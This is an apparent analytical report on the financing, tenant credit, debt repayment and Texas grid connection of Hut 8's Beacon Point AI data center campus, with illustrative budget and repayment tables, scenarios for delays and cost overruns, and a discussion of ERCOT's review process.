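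The jump came just after investors learned of plans much larger than the Hut 8 lease, including talks about guaranteeing up to $250 billion for OpenAI's data center leases. Articles about the lease mention the jump alongside the Financial Times story that named Nvidia as Hut 8's tenant, but the jump was not a reaction to that story, which appeared only later, on the Tuesday.

A price of 82 basis points corresponds to about a 1.4% chance per year that Nvidia defaults, under the usual assumption that investors would recover 40% of their money. Investors probably expected a lower chance than that, because sellers of this insurance also charge for taking the risk.

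The swaps are also of little use for judging most of the lease. A five-year contract bought in July 2026 ends in 2031, and Phase 1 is unlikely to produce rent before the second half of 2027, so the contract would cover less than four of the lease's 15 years. Bond investors look further ahead, and the project notes, due in 2042, paid only about one percentage point more than Nvidia's own 30-year bonds, according to 钟.

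### Whether Nvidia can pay for 15 years

Nvidia could easily afford the rent today. It earned $65.3 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026 (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). At that rate, it earns the first year's rent for both phases, about $1.05 billion, in a day and a half. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same quarter, more than the base-term rent for the whole campus. Even if its profit fell by 90%, it would earn about $26 billion a year, while the rent peaks at about $1.6 billion a year during the base term.

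Nvidia's other promises are a bigger threat to its credit. Its commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by November, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. That equals about two years of profit at the October rate. The Ohio guarantee alone could cost up to $105 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*. Nvidia may not lose this money, because much of it is for memory and other parts that it expects to sell inside its own products, and it will pay under the guarantee only if OpenAI does not. But these commitments would be hardest to meet in a slump, when Nvidia could be unable to sell the parts and also have to pay under its guarantees.

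About 93% of Nvidia's revenue comes from data centers. A lasting fall in demand for AI computing would cut its chip sales and the value of its stakes in customers, and would make it harder for subtenants to pay. Hut 8's tenant is therefore most likely to run into financial trouble when a replacement would be hardest to find, because the same fall in demand would make Beacon Point harder to fill. A tenant with the same credit rating but income from many industries would be safer.

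Ratings can change a great deal in 15 years. General Electric had S&P's top rating until March 2009, and by October 2018 it had fallen seven steps to BBB+. It did not default, and a landlord with a General Electric lease would still have had a claim to the full rent. A similar decline at Nvidia would lower the value of the project notes and raise the cost of new borrowing for Hut 8 long before it put the rent at risk.

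If each set of chips lasts five or six years, someone will have to fill the building two or three times before the base term ends. Nvidia counts this in favor of its long commitments, because every replacement is another sale. That is true if customers still want its chips in the 2030s. If they prefer a competitor's, Hut 8 would still collect the same rent, but Nvidia would have to rent the building to companies that use rival hardware, if its agreements allow it, or pay for empty space.

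Outsiders will have trouble following Nvidia's lease commitments, because a company does not put a lease on its balance sheet until the lease begins. In February, Fortune (2026) cited a Moody's estimate of about $662 billion in leases that had not yet begun at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Nvidia discloses its own total in the notes to its accounts. In January 2026, before Hut 8 announced either Beacon Point lease, it was $22.7 billion, mostly for data centers for Nvidia's own research. The two Beacon Point leases would nearly double it. If the total later falls without a matching rise in the leases on Nvidia's balance sheet, Nvidia may have transferred some leases to other companies.

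## How the construction is financed

Hut 8 used the lease to raise the money for Phase 1. On 9 June 2026, about five weeks after Hut 8 announced the lease, one of its subsidiaries completed the sale of $4.25 billion of bonds (the "project notes"). Until the tenant can move in and starts paying rent, the noteholders depend on Hut 8 and its contractors to finish the building.

### From a signed lease to construction money

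The borrower is Beacon Point DC LLC, which Hut 8 wholly owns. Hut 8 (2026) described the main terms when it priced the notes on 4 June. The arrangement works roughly like this:

1. The subsidiary owns the project and leases it to the tenant, so the rent comes to the subsidiary and not directly to Hut 8.
2. The subsidiary sells notes to investors, who hand over the full $4.25 billion at the start.
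3. In return, the noteholders get first claim on nearly everything the subsidiary owns. Its direct parent, Beacon Point Holding LLC, also pledges its ownership of the subsidiary.
4. The subsidiary spends the cash on construction, reserves and fees.
5. Once the tenant pays rent, the subsidiary pays the noteholders. Hut 8 can take what is left, subject to any conditions in the notes.

The ownership pledge would matter most in a default, when it would let noteholders take over the subsidiary as a going concern, with its lease and contracts, instead of selling land and equipment piece by piece. Keeping the lease is important because a half-built data center is worth much more with a tenant waiting for it.

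Even when notes are non-recourse, a parent company sometimes gives a completion guarantee, promising to finish the building whatever it costs. Hut 8 mentioned no such guarantee when it priced or closed the notes. But it sold them privately to large institutions and investors outside the United States, so it did not have to publish a full prospectus, and a limited guarantee could exist without appearing in a press release. Hut 8 would normally disclose a material guarantee in the footnotes to its financial statements.

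Finance chief Sean Glennan told analysts in May that Hut 8 had first discussed a bank loan for River Bend. The banks would have lent about 85% of the project's cost, and later about 90%, at 2.25 to 2.4 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark overnight interest rate. The bonds covered about 95%. Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised Hut 8 on both sets of notes, calls that the highest share ever for a bond of this kind. On a $3.4 billion project, borrowing 95% instead of 85% reduces the amount the parent must contribute by about $340 million.

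Bonds also last longer. Genoot said many comparable projects had borrowed for three to five years and would then need a new loan. If lenders had lost interest in AI by then, the owner could struggle to get one even if the building was good.

The drawback of bonds is that the issuer pays interest on money it has not yet spent, whereas a lender usually pays out a construction loan in stages. Each $1 billion of unspent Beacon Point money costs Hut 8 about $61 million a year in interest, of which it would recover $40 million if the cash earned 4%. Glennan said interest income would offset much of this cost at River Bend. He also said Hut 8 can never repay the River Bend notes early, so it cannot refinance them more cheaply if interest rates fall.

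Hut 8 still held most of the money at midyear. Hut 8 (2026) reported $6.79 billion of restricted cash as of 30 June, up from $2.4 million at the end of 2025. Restricted cash is money a company may use only for particular purposes, in this case presumably the two projects. The restricted cash made up more than four-fifths of the $8.1 billion of cash and bitcoin that Hut 8 (2026) presented in August as a strong liquidity position. The restricted balance should fall as construction proceeds, so outsiders can use it as a rough check on spending.

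### The terms, and the River Bend notes

The Beacon Point notes pay 6.129% annual interest in two installments, on 30 May and 30 November. Interest payments began in November 2026. Repayment of the $4.25 billion principal runs from 30 May 2030 to 30 November 2042, with no large final payment that would force the subsidiary to borrow again.

Hut 8 (2026) announced at closing that Moody's had rated the notes Baa2, the second-lowest of its ten investment-grade ratings. The interest rate was 1.65 percentage points above the yield on US Treasuries, the government bonds investors use as a benchmark for low-risk lending.

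| | River Bend | Beacon Point Phase 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Amount | $3.25 billion | $4.25 billion |
| Interest rate | 6.192% | 6.129% |
| Margin over US Treasuries | 1.85 points | 1.65 points |
| Rating | BBB- (S&P and Fitch) | Baa2 (Moody's) |
| Debt per dollar of base-term rent | 46 cents | 43 cents |

The narrower margin saves about $8.5 million a year on $4.25 billion. But the interest rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points, because Treasury yields had risen by about 0.14 percentage points between the two sales.

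Hut 8 cites the Baa2 rating as a sign of progress because it is one step above the equivalent of BBB-. But different agencies rated the two sets of notes, and agencies often rate the same borrower one step apart. Hut 8 also borrowed slightly less relative to the rent at Beacon Point, which would make those notes safer even if investors' opinion of the company had not improved.

Hut 8 described the Beacon Point notes as the largest, cheapest and highest-rated investment-grade bond for building a data center with a single sponsor. That description depends heavily on the single-sponsor condition. In May, the rating agency KBRA (2026) gave a BBB rating, equivalent to Baa2, to $14 billion of notes for a data center campus in Michigan. Those notes are more than three times as large, but the project has two sponsors, Related Digital and Blackstone.

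### What the project costs

Hut 8 has not given a total cost for Phase 1. Genoot told analysts to expect $9 million to $11 million per megawatt, the same range as at River Bend, but did not specify whether he meant IT or utility capacity. The total would be $3.2 billion to $3.9 billion based on 352 MW of IT capacity, or $4.5 billion to $5.5 billion based on 500 MW of utility capacity.

The lower range seems more likely, because management has described Phase 1 as fully funded by non-recourse debt, and $4.25 billion of notes would not cover a $4.5 billion building. River Bend is some evidence for the higher range. Its $3.25 billion of notes cover 95% of the cost, which implies a total of about $3.4 billion, or $14 million per megawatt of IT capacity. But that total probably includes interest and reserves as well as construction.

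Adding those items gives a rough budget for Beacon Point. The construction range comes from Hut 8, the interest is calculated from the terms of the notes, and the other two figures are assumptions based on typical amounts for this kind of project.

| Use of the money | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Construction of 352 MW at $9 million to $11 million per megawatt | $3.17–3.87 billion |
| Interest up to and including 30 November 2027 | $0.38 billion |
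| Reserve covering six months of payments on the notes | $0.13–0.24 billion |
| Fees, at 1% of the notes | $0.04 billion |
| Total | About $3.7–4.5 billion |

The notes would cover any cost in the lower or middle part of this range. At the top, they would fall almost $300 million short, not counting any interest earned on unspent cash.

Hut 8's own contribution is also unknown. If the notes cover 95% of the cost, as at River Bend, the project costs about $4.47 billion in total and Hut 8 has put in about $224 million. At River Bend, the company recovered $184 million of its earlier spending from the bond proceeds at closing. It did not list such a repayment among the uses of the Beacon Point notes, so whatever it had already invested in Beacon Point has probably stayed in the project.

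Hut 8 puts the capital investment in each phase at about $8.5 billion on its website, but that figure covers "data center and compute infrastructure". It therefore seems to include at least some equipment that the tenant or its customers will buy, so it doesn't help in judging whether $4.25 billion is enough.

### Repaying the notes from the rent

Hut 8 furnished an exhibit of illustrative financial information about the project with its 4 June filing, and that exhibit is the source for projected payments. The calculation here is a separate illustration that assumes 26 equal half-yearly payments from May 2030 to November 2042, each covering interest and repaying part of the debt.

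Before May 2030, the subsidiary pays only interest, about $260 million a year. Repaying the $4.25 billion in 26 equal half-yearly payments then takes about $240 million each time, or $479 million a year. At the half-yearly interest rate of 3.0645%, 26 payments of $1 are worth about $17.74 at the start, and dividing $4.25 billion by 17.74 gives the size of each payment.

The table assumes that the tenant starts paying full rent at the end of November 2027.

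| Year to 30 November | Estimated rent | Paid to noteholders | Rent per dollar paid | Debt left at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $527 million | $260 million | $2.02 | $4.25 billion |
| 2030 | $559 million | $479 million | $1.17 | $4.03 billion |
| 2035 | $648 million | $479 million | $1.35 | $2.69 billion |
| 2040 | $751 million | $479 million | $1.57 | $0.89 billion |
| 2042 | $797 million | $479 million | $1.66 | None |

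After paying the noteholders, the project would have only about $80 million left in 2030, the lowest amount of any year. That is the third year of the lease, when repayment begins and the rent has had little time to grow. In each of the previous two years, the project would have more than $260 million left. The terms of the notes determine whether Hut 8 can withdraw this money immediately or must leave some of it in the subsidiary. Project lenders often block such withdrawals when income is too close to the debt payments.

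The actual payments may well rise over time. If they grew by 3% a year along with the rent, they would start at about $410 million in 2030 and reach about $580 million in 2042. Rent would be about 1.37 times the payments every year, so no year would be tight. Assuming equal payments makes the early years look worse and the later ones better.

With equal payments, Hut 8 would keep about $3 billion of the $9.8 billion in rent over the base term, before tax and head-office costs. Noteholders would receive about $2.9 billion in interest over the life of the notes, plus the $4.25 billion they lent.

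Much of the rent is paid years into the lease, so its value to a lender is well below $9.8 billion. Discounted at the notes' rate of 6.129%, the base-term rent is worth about $6.1 billion when the lease starts. This assumes that each year's rent is paid at the end of the year. Monthly payments would add about $0.2 billion. Discounted a further year and a half, to June 2026, the $6.1 billion was worth about $5.6 billion.

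Investors were willing to lend perhaps 95% of the building's cost because the loan is only about 70% of what the rent should be worth on the day the lease begins. The remaining $1.8 billion or so of that value is Hut 8's reward for finding the site, signing the tenant and delivering on time. It is worth less than that to Hut 8's shareholders, because they are paid after the noteholders and would want a return above 6.129%.

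The notes mature exactly 15 years after 30 November 2027, which suggests but does not prove that Hut 8 expected full rent to begin by about then. The financing documents describe six data halls, so the first handover, due in the third quarter of 2027, will probably cover only part of the building.

If all 15 years of rent instead began in July 2027, the base term would end in July 2042, several months before the last payment of about $240 million. The subsidiary would have to save for that payment, use its reserve or rely on a renewal. A later start avoids this problem but leaves less rent to cover the early payments.

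### Why the notes have a lower rating than the tenant

Hut 8 says its tenant was rated AA- or higher at the time of the note offering. The notes are rated at least five steps lower. The tenant has promised to pay rent for a finished data center, and the data center was not finished in June 2026.

However wealthy the tenant is, it would owe the subsidiary nothing for a building it never received. Genoot said S&P expects to upgrade the River Bend notes after construction, so the agency apparently considers the unfinished building one reason for the low rating. If Moody's views Beacon Point the same way, an upgrade in 2028 would suggest that the building is complete and the tenant is paying rent.

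Some risk remains because the subsidiary has only one building and one tenant, and no other income if either fails. A company with many sites could lose one to a hurricane or a long power failure and still pay its debts with income from the others.

If the tenant left, the noteholders would also face the risk that a replacement would pay less rent. Payments on the notes are $479 million a year, or about $113 a month per kilowatt of IT capacity, compared with estimated rent of $132 in the third year. If the tenant left then, a replacement could pay up to 14% less and still cover the payments. If the rent fell further, the noteholders would need the reserve or a claim against the old tenant to cover the shortfall.

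Other projects suggest that there is a limit to how much a strong tenant can raise a rating. An Oracle subsidiary leases the Michigan campus, and Oracle guarantees the leases. S&P rated Oracle BBB in 2025, well below AA-, yet the Michigan notes have a rating equivalent to Beacon Point's. KBRA lists construction among the main considerations for the Michigan project, as both a strength and a weakness. The comparison is imperfect because KBRA did not rate Beacon Point, but it is consistent with construction limiting Beacon Point's rating more than the tenant does.

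A long lease is not enough to make a data center investment grade. Moody's rated WULF Compute Ba2, which is below investment grade and three steps below the Beacon Point notes. The company is developing data centers in New York under long leases with AI-focused tenants. In *Bringing transparency to large scale AI data center financing*, Moody's says it considered how durable and predictable the contracted income was and how well the contracts protected it.

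### A six-month delay

If full rent started at the end of May 2028, six months later than in the table, about $263 million of rent would be delayed by half a year, or lost if the lease has a fixed end date. About $130 million in interest would still be due to the noteholders on 30 May 2028. Rent from any halls already in use would cover some of it.

The subsidiary would naturally draw the rest from the reserve. If the reserve holds six months of interest, it could cover that one payment but no more. Compensation from a late contractor might help, but contractors usually cap what they will pay, and the tenant may be claiming compensation from Hut 8 for the same delay. After that, the subsidiary would need money from Hut 8.

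Hut 8 would not be legally bound to provide the $130 million unless it had given a guarantee. It would still have a strong reason to pay, because it could otherwise lose a project in which its share could be worth well over $1 billion. The noteholders would lose money only if Hut 8 could not or would not pay and the building was worth less than the debt.

A delay of this length would be expensive but should be survivable. Even if the tenant still pays for a full 15 years, receiving all the rent six months later would lower its present value by about $180 million at a discount rate of 6.129%. By 2030, the rent would be only slightly lower than in the table and would still exceed the payments on the notes. It also helps that the first repayment of principal is due about two and a half years after full rent is expected to start.

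The tenant might cancel after a long delay, if the lease allows that. The noteholders would then have an unfinished building and no rent, and Hut 8 could lose its whole investment.

### A 10% cost overrun

At the midpoint of Hut 8's guidance, Phase 1 would cost about $3.5 billion to build, and a 10% overrun would add about $350 million. If the guidance refers to utility capacity, a 10% overrun would add about $500 million.

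The construction contract determines who pays first for cost overruns. Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor absorbs most of them, except those caused by changes that Hut 8 or the tenant requests, while under a cost-reimbursement contract, the subsidiary pays. Hut 8 did not say in its financing announcements which kind it has for Phase 1. Any spare money in the construction budget would also help cover overruns. At River Bend, Genoot said, surplus bond money can go back to Hut 8 if the work costs less than planned, so the budget there seems to include some spare money.

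If the subsidiary borrowed another $350 million on the same terms, its payments from 2030 would rise by about $40 million a year. Rent in 2030 would then be about 1.08 times the payments instead of 1.17, leaving very little margin if anything else went wrong.

Borrowing more during construction might not be possible. Glennan said the River Bend structure lets Hut 8 add debt once the project is stable, which would be too late to pay for finishing a building. Hut 8 would probably have to pay for any overrun the budget couldn't absorb. On 30 June, the company and its subsidiaries had $234 million of unrestricted cash, so to cover $350 million it would have had to sell or borrow against bitcoin, or raise money elsewhere.

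A cost overrun and a delay could easily happen together, since a contractor that needs more time also has to pay its workers for longer. Hut 8 would then face extra bills while the tenant's rent was delayed.

### Phase 2 has no announced financing

The $4.25 billion is for Phase 1 and the on-site substation. When Hut 8 announced the second lease in July, it described only Phase 1 as financed, although crews were already preparing the Phase 2 site and Hut 8 had obtained equipment with long delivery times. Hut 8 was most likely paying for that work itself, since no Phase 2 lender had appeared yet.

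In early August, Hut 8 was preparing the financing and expected to give details "in the coming weeks", according to The Block's *Hut 8 shares slip after mild Q2 revenue miss*. In its third-quarter results on 4 November, Hut 8 (2026) referred to more "committed, non-dilutive funding capacity", meaning promised money that does not require new shares. That could include a loan for Phase 2, but the phrase does not identify a project.

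As of 5 December 2026, Hut 8 does not seem to have announced a bond or loan for Phase 2. According to secwatch.observer's summary of the newest filing, dated 1 December, Hut 8 will fund its newly leased 200 MW site at the project level and expects to issue no shares for it. The summary does not mention funding for Phase 2.

The lack of a financing announcement for Phase 2 is not yet alarming. Hut 8 closed the notes for River Bend and Phase 1 roughly 11 to 16 months before it expected to deliver the first hall of each. The first Phase 2 hall is due in the second quarter of 2028, so on the same schedule the financing would close between about December 2026 and the middle of 2027. If Hut 8 has no financing by summer 2027, it will have to spend much more of its own money or slow the work.

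Waiting to borrow for Phase 2 exposes Hut 8 to changes in interest rates and in investors' willingness to buy AI debt. Both leases fix the rent, so Hut 8 can't pass higher borrowing costs on to the tenant. If it borrowed $4.25 billion for Phase 2 with the same repayment pattern as Phase 1 but at 7.129%, it would pay about $507 million a year, $28 million more than for Phase 1. Rent in the third year would be about 1.10 times the payments. Lenders might accept that, or lend less and ask Hut 8 to put in more.

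Phase 2 will also share a campus with buildings and equipment pledged to the Phase 1 noteholders. If Phase 2 needs the Phase 1 substation, its lenders will want a guaranteed right to use it even if the Phase 1 borrower defaults.

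## How the site gets its electricity

Hut 8 expects first power at Beacon Point in the first quarter of 2027, but a state review of large electricity users was still under way in late 2026 and could affect how much power the site gets.

### Who does what on the Texas grid

AEP Texas, a subsidiary of American Electric Power, owns the power lines and substations that serve the site. It delivers electricity but does not sell it. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the grid that covers most of the state, though it owns no lines. It balances supply and demand and checks whether the grid can carry large new users. The Public Utility Commission of Texas writes the rules, sets AEP Texas's delivery charges and oversees ERCOT.

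A large user normally gets connected in five steps:

1. The developer applies to the wires company, giving the location, the amount of power and the date it wants to start.
2. The wires company studies the effect on its network, and ERCOT reviews the study. They might find, for example, that one line would overheat on a hot afternoon if a neighboring line failed.
3. The developer and the wires company sign an interconnection agreement, which covers the capacity, the equipment to build and the money the developer must put up.
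4. Crews build the substation and any new lines.
5. After tests, and with ERCOT's approval, the wires company switches on the connection.

Beacon Point is at the fourth step, since Hut 8 has its agreement with AEP Texas. Bloomberg Law described the site as approved for "as much as" 1 gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW). That is the maximum, and delivery of the full amount on a given day isn't guaranteed.

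### Why a signed agreement is worth more than a place in the queue

In June 2026, large users were asking to connect 438 GW to the ERCOT grid, almost 90% of it for data centers (Walton, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*, 2026). By early August the estimate had reached 474 GW (Walton, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*, 2026). The 36 GW increase equals 36 campuses the size of Beacon Point. ERCOT's record demand is 91.1 GW, set on 22 July (Nexithon Technologies, *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room*, 2026).

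Many of these requests are speculative, and Texas will not build five times its present grid to meet them. Applying costs little compared with building a data center, and a developer can apply in several places for a project it intends to build once. Power plants have a longer record in such queues, and only 13% of the US plants that applied to connect between 2000 and 2020 were built, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures that Nexithon Technologies cites. The share for data centers may be higher or lower.

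By the time a developer signs an agreement, the wires company has normally studied the site and worked out what to build. Few projects get that far. In May, only about a sixth of Hut 8's 8,375 MW pipeline had reached the stages it labels "development" and "construction". Hut 8 classes a site as under development once it has a definitive agreement for land, power or both.

The site that Hut 8 leased on 1 December already has a working power connection, so Hut 8 expects to finish that site before Beacon Point's first hall, even though it signed the lease almost seven months later. secwatch.observer reports that Hut 8 has given notice to remove about 200 MW of American Bitcoin's mining machines, apparently to make room for the new tenant.

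The agreement with AEP Texas also leaves Hut 8 exposed to delay. Regulated utilities rarely compensate customers for income lost to a late connection. If AEP Texas finished six months late, Hut 8 might owe the tenant damages and be unable to recover them from anyone.

### ERCOT's new review

A signed agreement may not settle how much power a site gets, because Texas changed its process for reviewing large requests in 2026. ERCOT used to review them one at a time, so each new project could upset the assumptions behind the studies of others nearby. In June the commission adopted a plan to streamline approvals by having ERCOT assess many projects together, starting with a group called "Batch Zero". Cobler (2026) described the proposal just before the vote in *Texas grid regulator to consider new rules for data centers*.

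ERCOT sorts the projects in Batch Zero into "base load" and "studied load". Judging by the names, it takes base load as given and then works out how much studied load the grid can also carry. Oncor, the wires company in the Dallas area, had 312 GW of large requests at the end of September, according to Nexithon Technologies, but submitted only 45 GW to Batch Zero. ERCOT provisionally classed 24 GW of that as base load, including 10 GW already receiving power, and 21 GW as studied load.

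On the August results call, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald asked whether Beacon Point was "grandfathered", or exempt from new requirements because it was already under way. Management said it was "very confident" in the package it had submitted during the batch process and had voluntarily given the commission information on the site's water and power use, but it did not clearly confirm an exemption (Hut 8, 2026). The answer implies that Beacon Point went through the new process despite its signed agreement. Hut 8 did not say which class it expected.

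If ERCOT classes the whole campus as base load, the 1,000 MW is fairly safe. If it classes part of the campus as studied load, that part could get its power later than planned, or get less of it. Phase 2 seems more at risk, because it needs its power later and less of it has been built.

Classification also depends on an audit of data center requests that Governor Abbott ordered in August. ERCOT delayed its Batch Zero review because of the audit, which it aimed to finish by December, according to Walton's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (2026). Patel's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) reports that developers that withhold required information could lose access to the grid.

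The state also paused new data center connections during the audit. It is unclear whether the pause could delay a site that has an agreement but no power yet. In November, management still described Phase 1 as on schedule, which suggests it did not expect the pause to delay first power.

### What must still be built, and who pays

Beacon Point needs an on-site substation to reduce the grid's high voltage to a level the buildings can use. It also needs a link from the substation to AEP Texas's network, and possibly upgrades farther away. Hut 8 has not published a list of the upgrades.

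The site is across from the Lon C. Hill power station and near an AEP Texas substation, according to *Company planning data center in Nueces County supports Abbott's audit*. High-voltage lines tend to meet at power stations, so the campus should need only a short link to the grid. Being nearby does not give it a claim on the station's output, which goes to the whole grid. A line 50 miles away could also lack spare capacity, so the grid may need upgrades elsewhere even if the link is short.

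Large transformers and high-voltage switches can take years to arrive. Hut 8's early orders reduce the risk of waiting for a transformer, but they may not cover equipment that AEP Texas has to buy for its side of the connection.

The project notes help pay for the on-site substation. According to Hut 8's public web page *Beacon Point*, the company has "pre-funded" all the infrastructure needed to serve its load, so none of the cost will reach residential customers. The claim is most plausible for equipment that serves only the campus. It is harder to check for upgrades farther away, because Texas generally spreads the cost of the shared high-voltage network over all its users. Hut 8 gives no dollar amount and does not say whether it has paid the money outright or posted some of it as refundable security.

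Once the campus is running, it will also pay toward the shared network. A large user's share depends on how much power it draws during the grid's busiest 15 minutes in each month from June through September. At an illustrative charge of $70 per kilowatt a year, a site drawing 500 MW at those times would pay $35 million a year. Bitcoin miners often switch off to avoid the charge, but an AI data center would have to idle far more expensive machines to do the same.

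### Power in steps

The 1,000 MW will probably not arrive all at once. Hut 8 refers to "initial energization" in early 2027, and its web page describes energizing the site in phases. The two phases need the power at different times, but The Energy Mag's *Hut 8 Jumps 14% on $9.8 Billion Lease* notes that both rely on the same agreement with AEP Texas.

If the six halls in Phase 1 are the same size, each has about 59 MW of IT capacity and needs about 83 MW from the grid. Phase 1 needs its full 500 MW only when the tenant is using all six halls. The second 500 MW can follow as Phase 2 fills up from 2028.

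Supplying the power in stages is therefore harmless if there is enough for each hall when it is finished. If only 250 MW were available when all six halls were ready, the site could run about three of them. Hut 8 could then lose about $22 million a month in rent, unless the lease requires the tenant to pay for halls without power.

Hut 8 could therefore truthfully announce first power with 100 MW available, enough to test and open one hall but not to earn the full rent. The capacity available and the dates of later increases would be more useful to know than the date of first power.

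### Why 500 MW serves 352 MW of computers

Phase 1 has 500 MW of utility capacity for 352 MW of IT capacity, a ratio of 1.42 to 1. The other 148 MW covers cooling, electrical losses, lighting and some margin. The connection has to be large enough for the hottest afternoon of the year, when the cooling system uses the most power.

The 1.42 ratio compares two capacity limits. It resembles power usage effectiveness (PUE), the usual measure of a data center's efficiency, but PUE is the energy the whole site uses, normally over a year, divided by the energy its computers use. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and other overheads add 20% to the computers' consumption. Nobody can measure this data center's PUE until it is running.

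Hut 8's redesign of Phase 1 shows how the two measures differ. Hut 8 said it increased IT capacity from 224 MW to 352 MW "within the same land and utility footprint". If the utility capacity was always 500 MW, the ratio of utility capacity to IT capacity fell from 2.23 to 1.42, mostly because Hut 8 planned to use more of the connection. River Bend's lower ratio of 1.35 does not prove that it will waste less energy.

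Large new data centers commonly report a PUE of 1.1 to 1.3. The table applies several values to Phase 1, assuming the computers run at full power all year and electricity costs $50 per megawatt-hour.

| PUE | Power drawn by the site | Unused utility capacity | Electricity cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 387 MW | 113 MW | $170 million |
| 1.2 | 422 MW | 78 MW | $185 million |
| 1.3 | 458 MW | 42 MW | $200 million |
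| 1.42 | 500 MW | None | $219 million |

Each figure is an annual average. A site with a PUE of 1.2 could still draw nearly 500 MW in August, so Hut 8 could not necessarily lease the unused 78 MW to someone else.

### Who buys the electricity

AEP Texas only delivers power, so another company has to supply it. Large users in this part of Texas usually sign a contract with a retail electricity provider, at a fixed price or one that follows the wholesale market. Hut 8 has not disclosed who will sign the contract for Beacon Point, but under the triple-net lease the tenant pays for the power whoever signs.

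The supplier has no claim on Hut 8 if the tenant buys the electricity. If Hut 8's subsidiary buys it and bills the tenant, the subsidiary may have to post security with the supplier, and it would owe the bill even if the tenant paid late. That bill would be about $15 million a month at a PUE of 1.2 and $50 per megawatt-hour.

Wholesale electricity prices in Texas can rise far above $50 per megawatt-hour, though the state has capped them at $5,000 since 2022. Without a fixed-price contract, a site drawing 422 MW would spend $21,000 an hour at $50 and $2.1 million an hour at the cap. At the cap, 21 hours of electricity would cost as much as the tenant pays in rent in a month.

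An AI company can tolerate much higher power prices than a bitcoin miner, whose largest cost is usually electricity. If Anthropic's $35 billion contract with Lambda covers one phase, it is worth about $666,000 an hour. Electricity at $50 a megawatt-hour would cost about 3% of that, and the price would have to reach about $1,600 to exceed the contract's hourly revenue. The users of Beacon Point will therefore want to keep running at almost any price, and would worry more about an order to shut down than about a few hours of high prices.

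### Senate Bill 6 and emergency cuts

Senate Bill 6, which Governor Abbott signed in June 2025, deals mainly with users of 75 MW or more. It is meant to weed out speculative requests, protect other customers from paying for unused lines, and give ERCOT more control in an emergency. During the February 2021 winter storm, ERCOT had utilities cut as much as 20,000 MW of demand, and millions of homes lost power.

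The law leaves many details to the commission. How it affects Beacon Point depends partly on dates that Hut 8 has not disclosed.

| Requirement | When it applies | Beacon Point |
|---|---|---|
| Pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, prove control of the land and show financial commitment | On a request for a new or larger connection | Uncertain, because Hut 8 may have applied before the law |
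| Disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas, and backup generators | On a request for a new or larger connection | Uncertain, though the 2026 audit also demands disclosures |
| Have equipment that lets the utility cut the site's power in an emergency | To large users connected after 31 December 2025 | Probably applies |
| Run backup generators or reduce demand when ERCOT orders it in an emergency | To sites whose backup can carry at least half their demand | Depends on the design and on how the rules treat earlier requests |

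Hut 8 was working on the site around when the law took effect. Blockspace's *Hut 8 Q3 earnings* lists an undisclosed 1 GW site in Texas among four that Hut 8 announced in August 2025. This was very probably Beacon Point. Studies for a connection of that size take months, so Hut 8 may well have applied before June 2025. Neither the application date nor the signing date is public. An early application would not necessarily exempt the project from every later rule.

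The study fee is trivial for a project of this size, but financial security could matter more. A draft of the commission's connection rule set the security at $50,000 per megawatt, which would be $50 million for the whole campus. The final terms could differ, and Hut 8 may already have posted that much under its agreement with AEP Texas.

Emergency cuts are the part of the law most likely to affect the finished data center. Whether they apply depends on when a site connects to the grid, and Beacon Point will connect in 2027 at the earliest. On the same reading of the Lambda contract, a full day without power would cost the users about $16 million in computing income. Hut 8 could also lose some of that day's rent, which is about $1.4 million, unless the lease makes the tenant pay during a grid emergency. Backup generators could keep the computers running until the fuel ran out.

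Senate Bill 6 also creates a voluntary program that pays large users to reduce demand when ERCOT expects a shortage. It would suit a bitcoin miner better than a company with customers waiting for its chips. The law also orders the commission to review how Texas divides the cost of the high-voltage network. Large users can avoid the charge for that network by switching off during a few summer peaks. Ending that option would make little difference to a site that runs all the time, but a higher charge would add to the tenant's bill.

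ERCOT also has to prepare for data centers that suddenly stop drawing power. Their computers may switch to backup power when the voltage dips, even for a fraction of a second. In July 2024, a fault on a line in northern Virginia caused data centers drawing about 1,500 MW to drop off the grid almost at once. Losing that much demand leaves the grid with too much power and can make it unstable. According to Guajardo, Hut 8 plans to use batteries at Beacon Point to limit the site's effect on voltage. If tests before energization showed that the batteries or controls did not work as planned, ERCOT could require changes before letting the site draw its full load.

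### Signs of trouble

First power is due by the end of March 2027, so the main transformers should be on site, or nearly there, by the end of 2026. A photograph or site report showing empty transformer foundations in January 2027 would be a bad sign for that schedule. Hut 8's "under construction" label is little help in judging progress, because the company applies it once it has a tenant and has begun site work. It applied the label to Phase 2's 500 MW shortly after 30 June, almost two years before the first Phase 2 hall is due (Hut 8, 2026).

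AEP Texas could also finish its own work late, even if Hut 8's substation is on time. The utility would normally need the commission's approval to build a long new high-voltage line, and its application would be public. If it applied in 2027 for a line near the site, that line would be very unlikely to be ready for the first halls, though it might be meant for Phase 2.

Hut 8 has consistently given 1,000 MW as the size of the connection. If it began to distinguish "firm" power from power that ERCOT can interrupt, or gave a lower figure for 2028, that could mean the tenant won't get everything it leased on time.

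A new ERCOT study would be more serious for Phase 2 than for Phase 1. The Batch Zero classification could lead to one, as could a change in the campus's design or the surrounding grid. Phase 2 has no announced financing, and lenders would probably want the study's result before committing billions of dollars. A delay in the study could therefore hold up construction well before the buildings needed power.

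If the grid connection is late or smaller than planned, Hut 8 might install gas generators. On the August call, Hut 8 described on-site generation as the fastest way to get power and said it was considering it at River Bend and other campuses. Generators at Beacon Point could simply be backup or supply an expansion. But if Hut 8 announced them for the existing 704 MW of IT capacity shortly before a data hall was due, they would more likely be replacing grid power that had not arrived.

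## How the data center is designed and built

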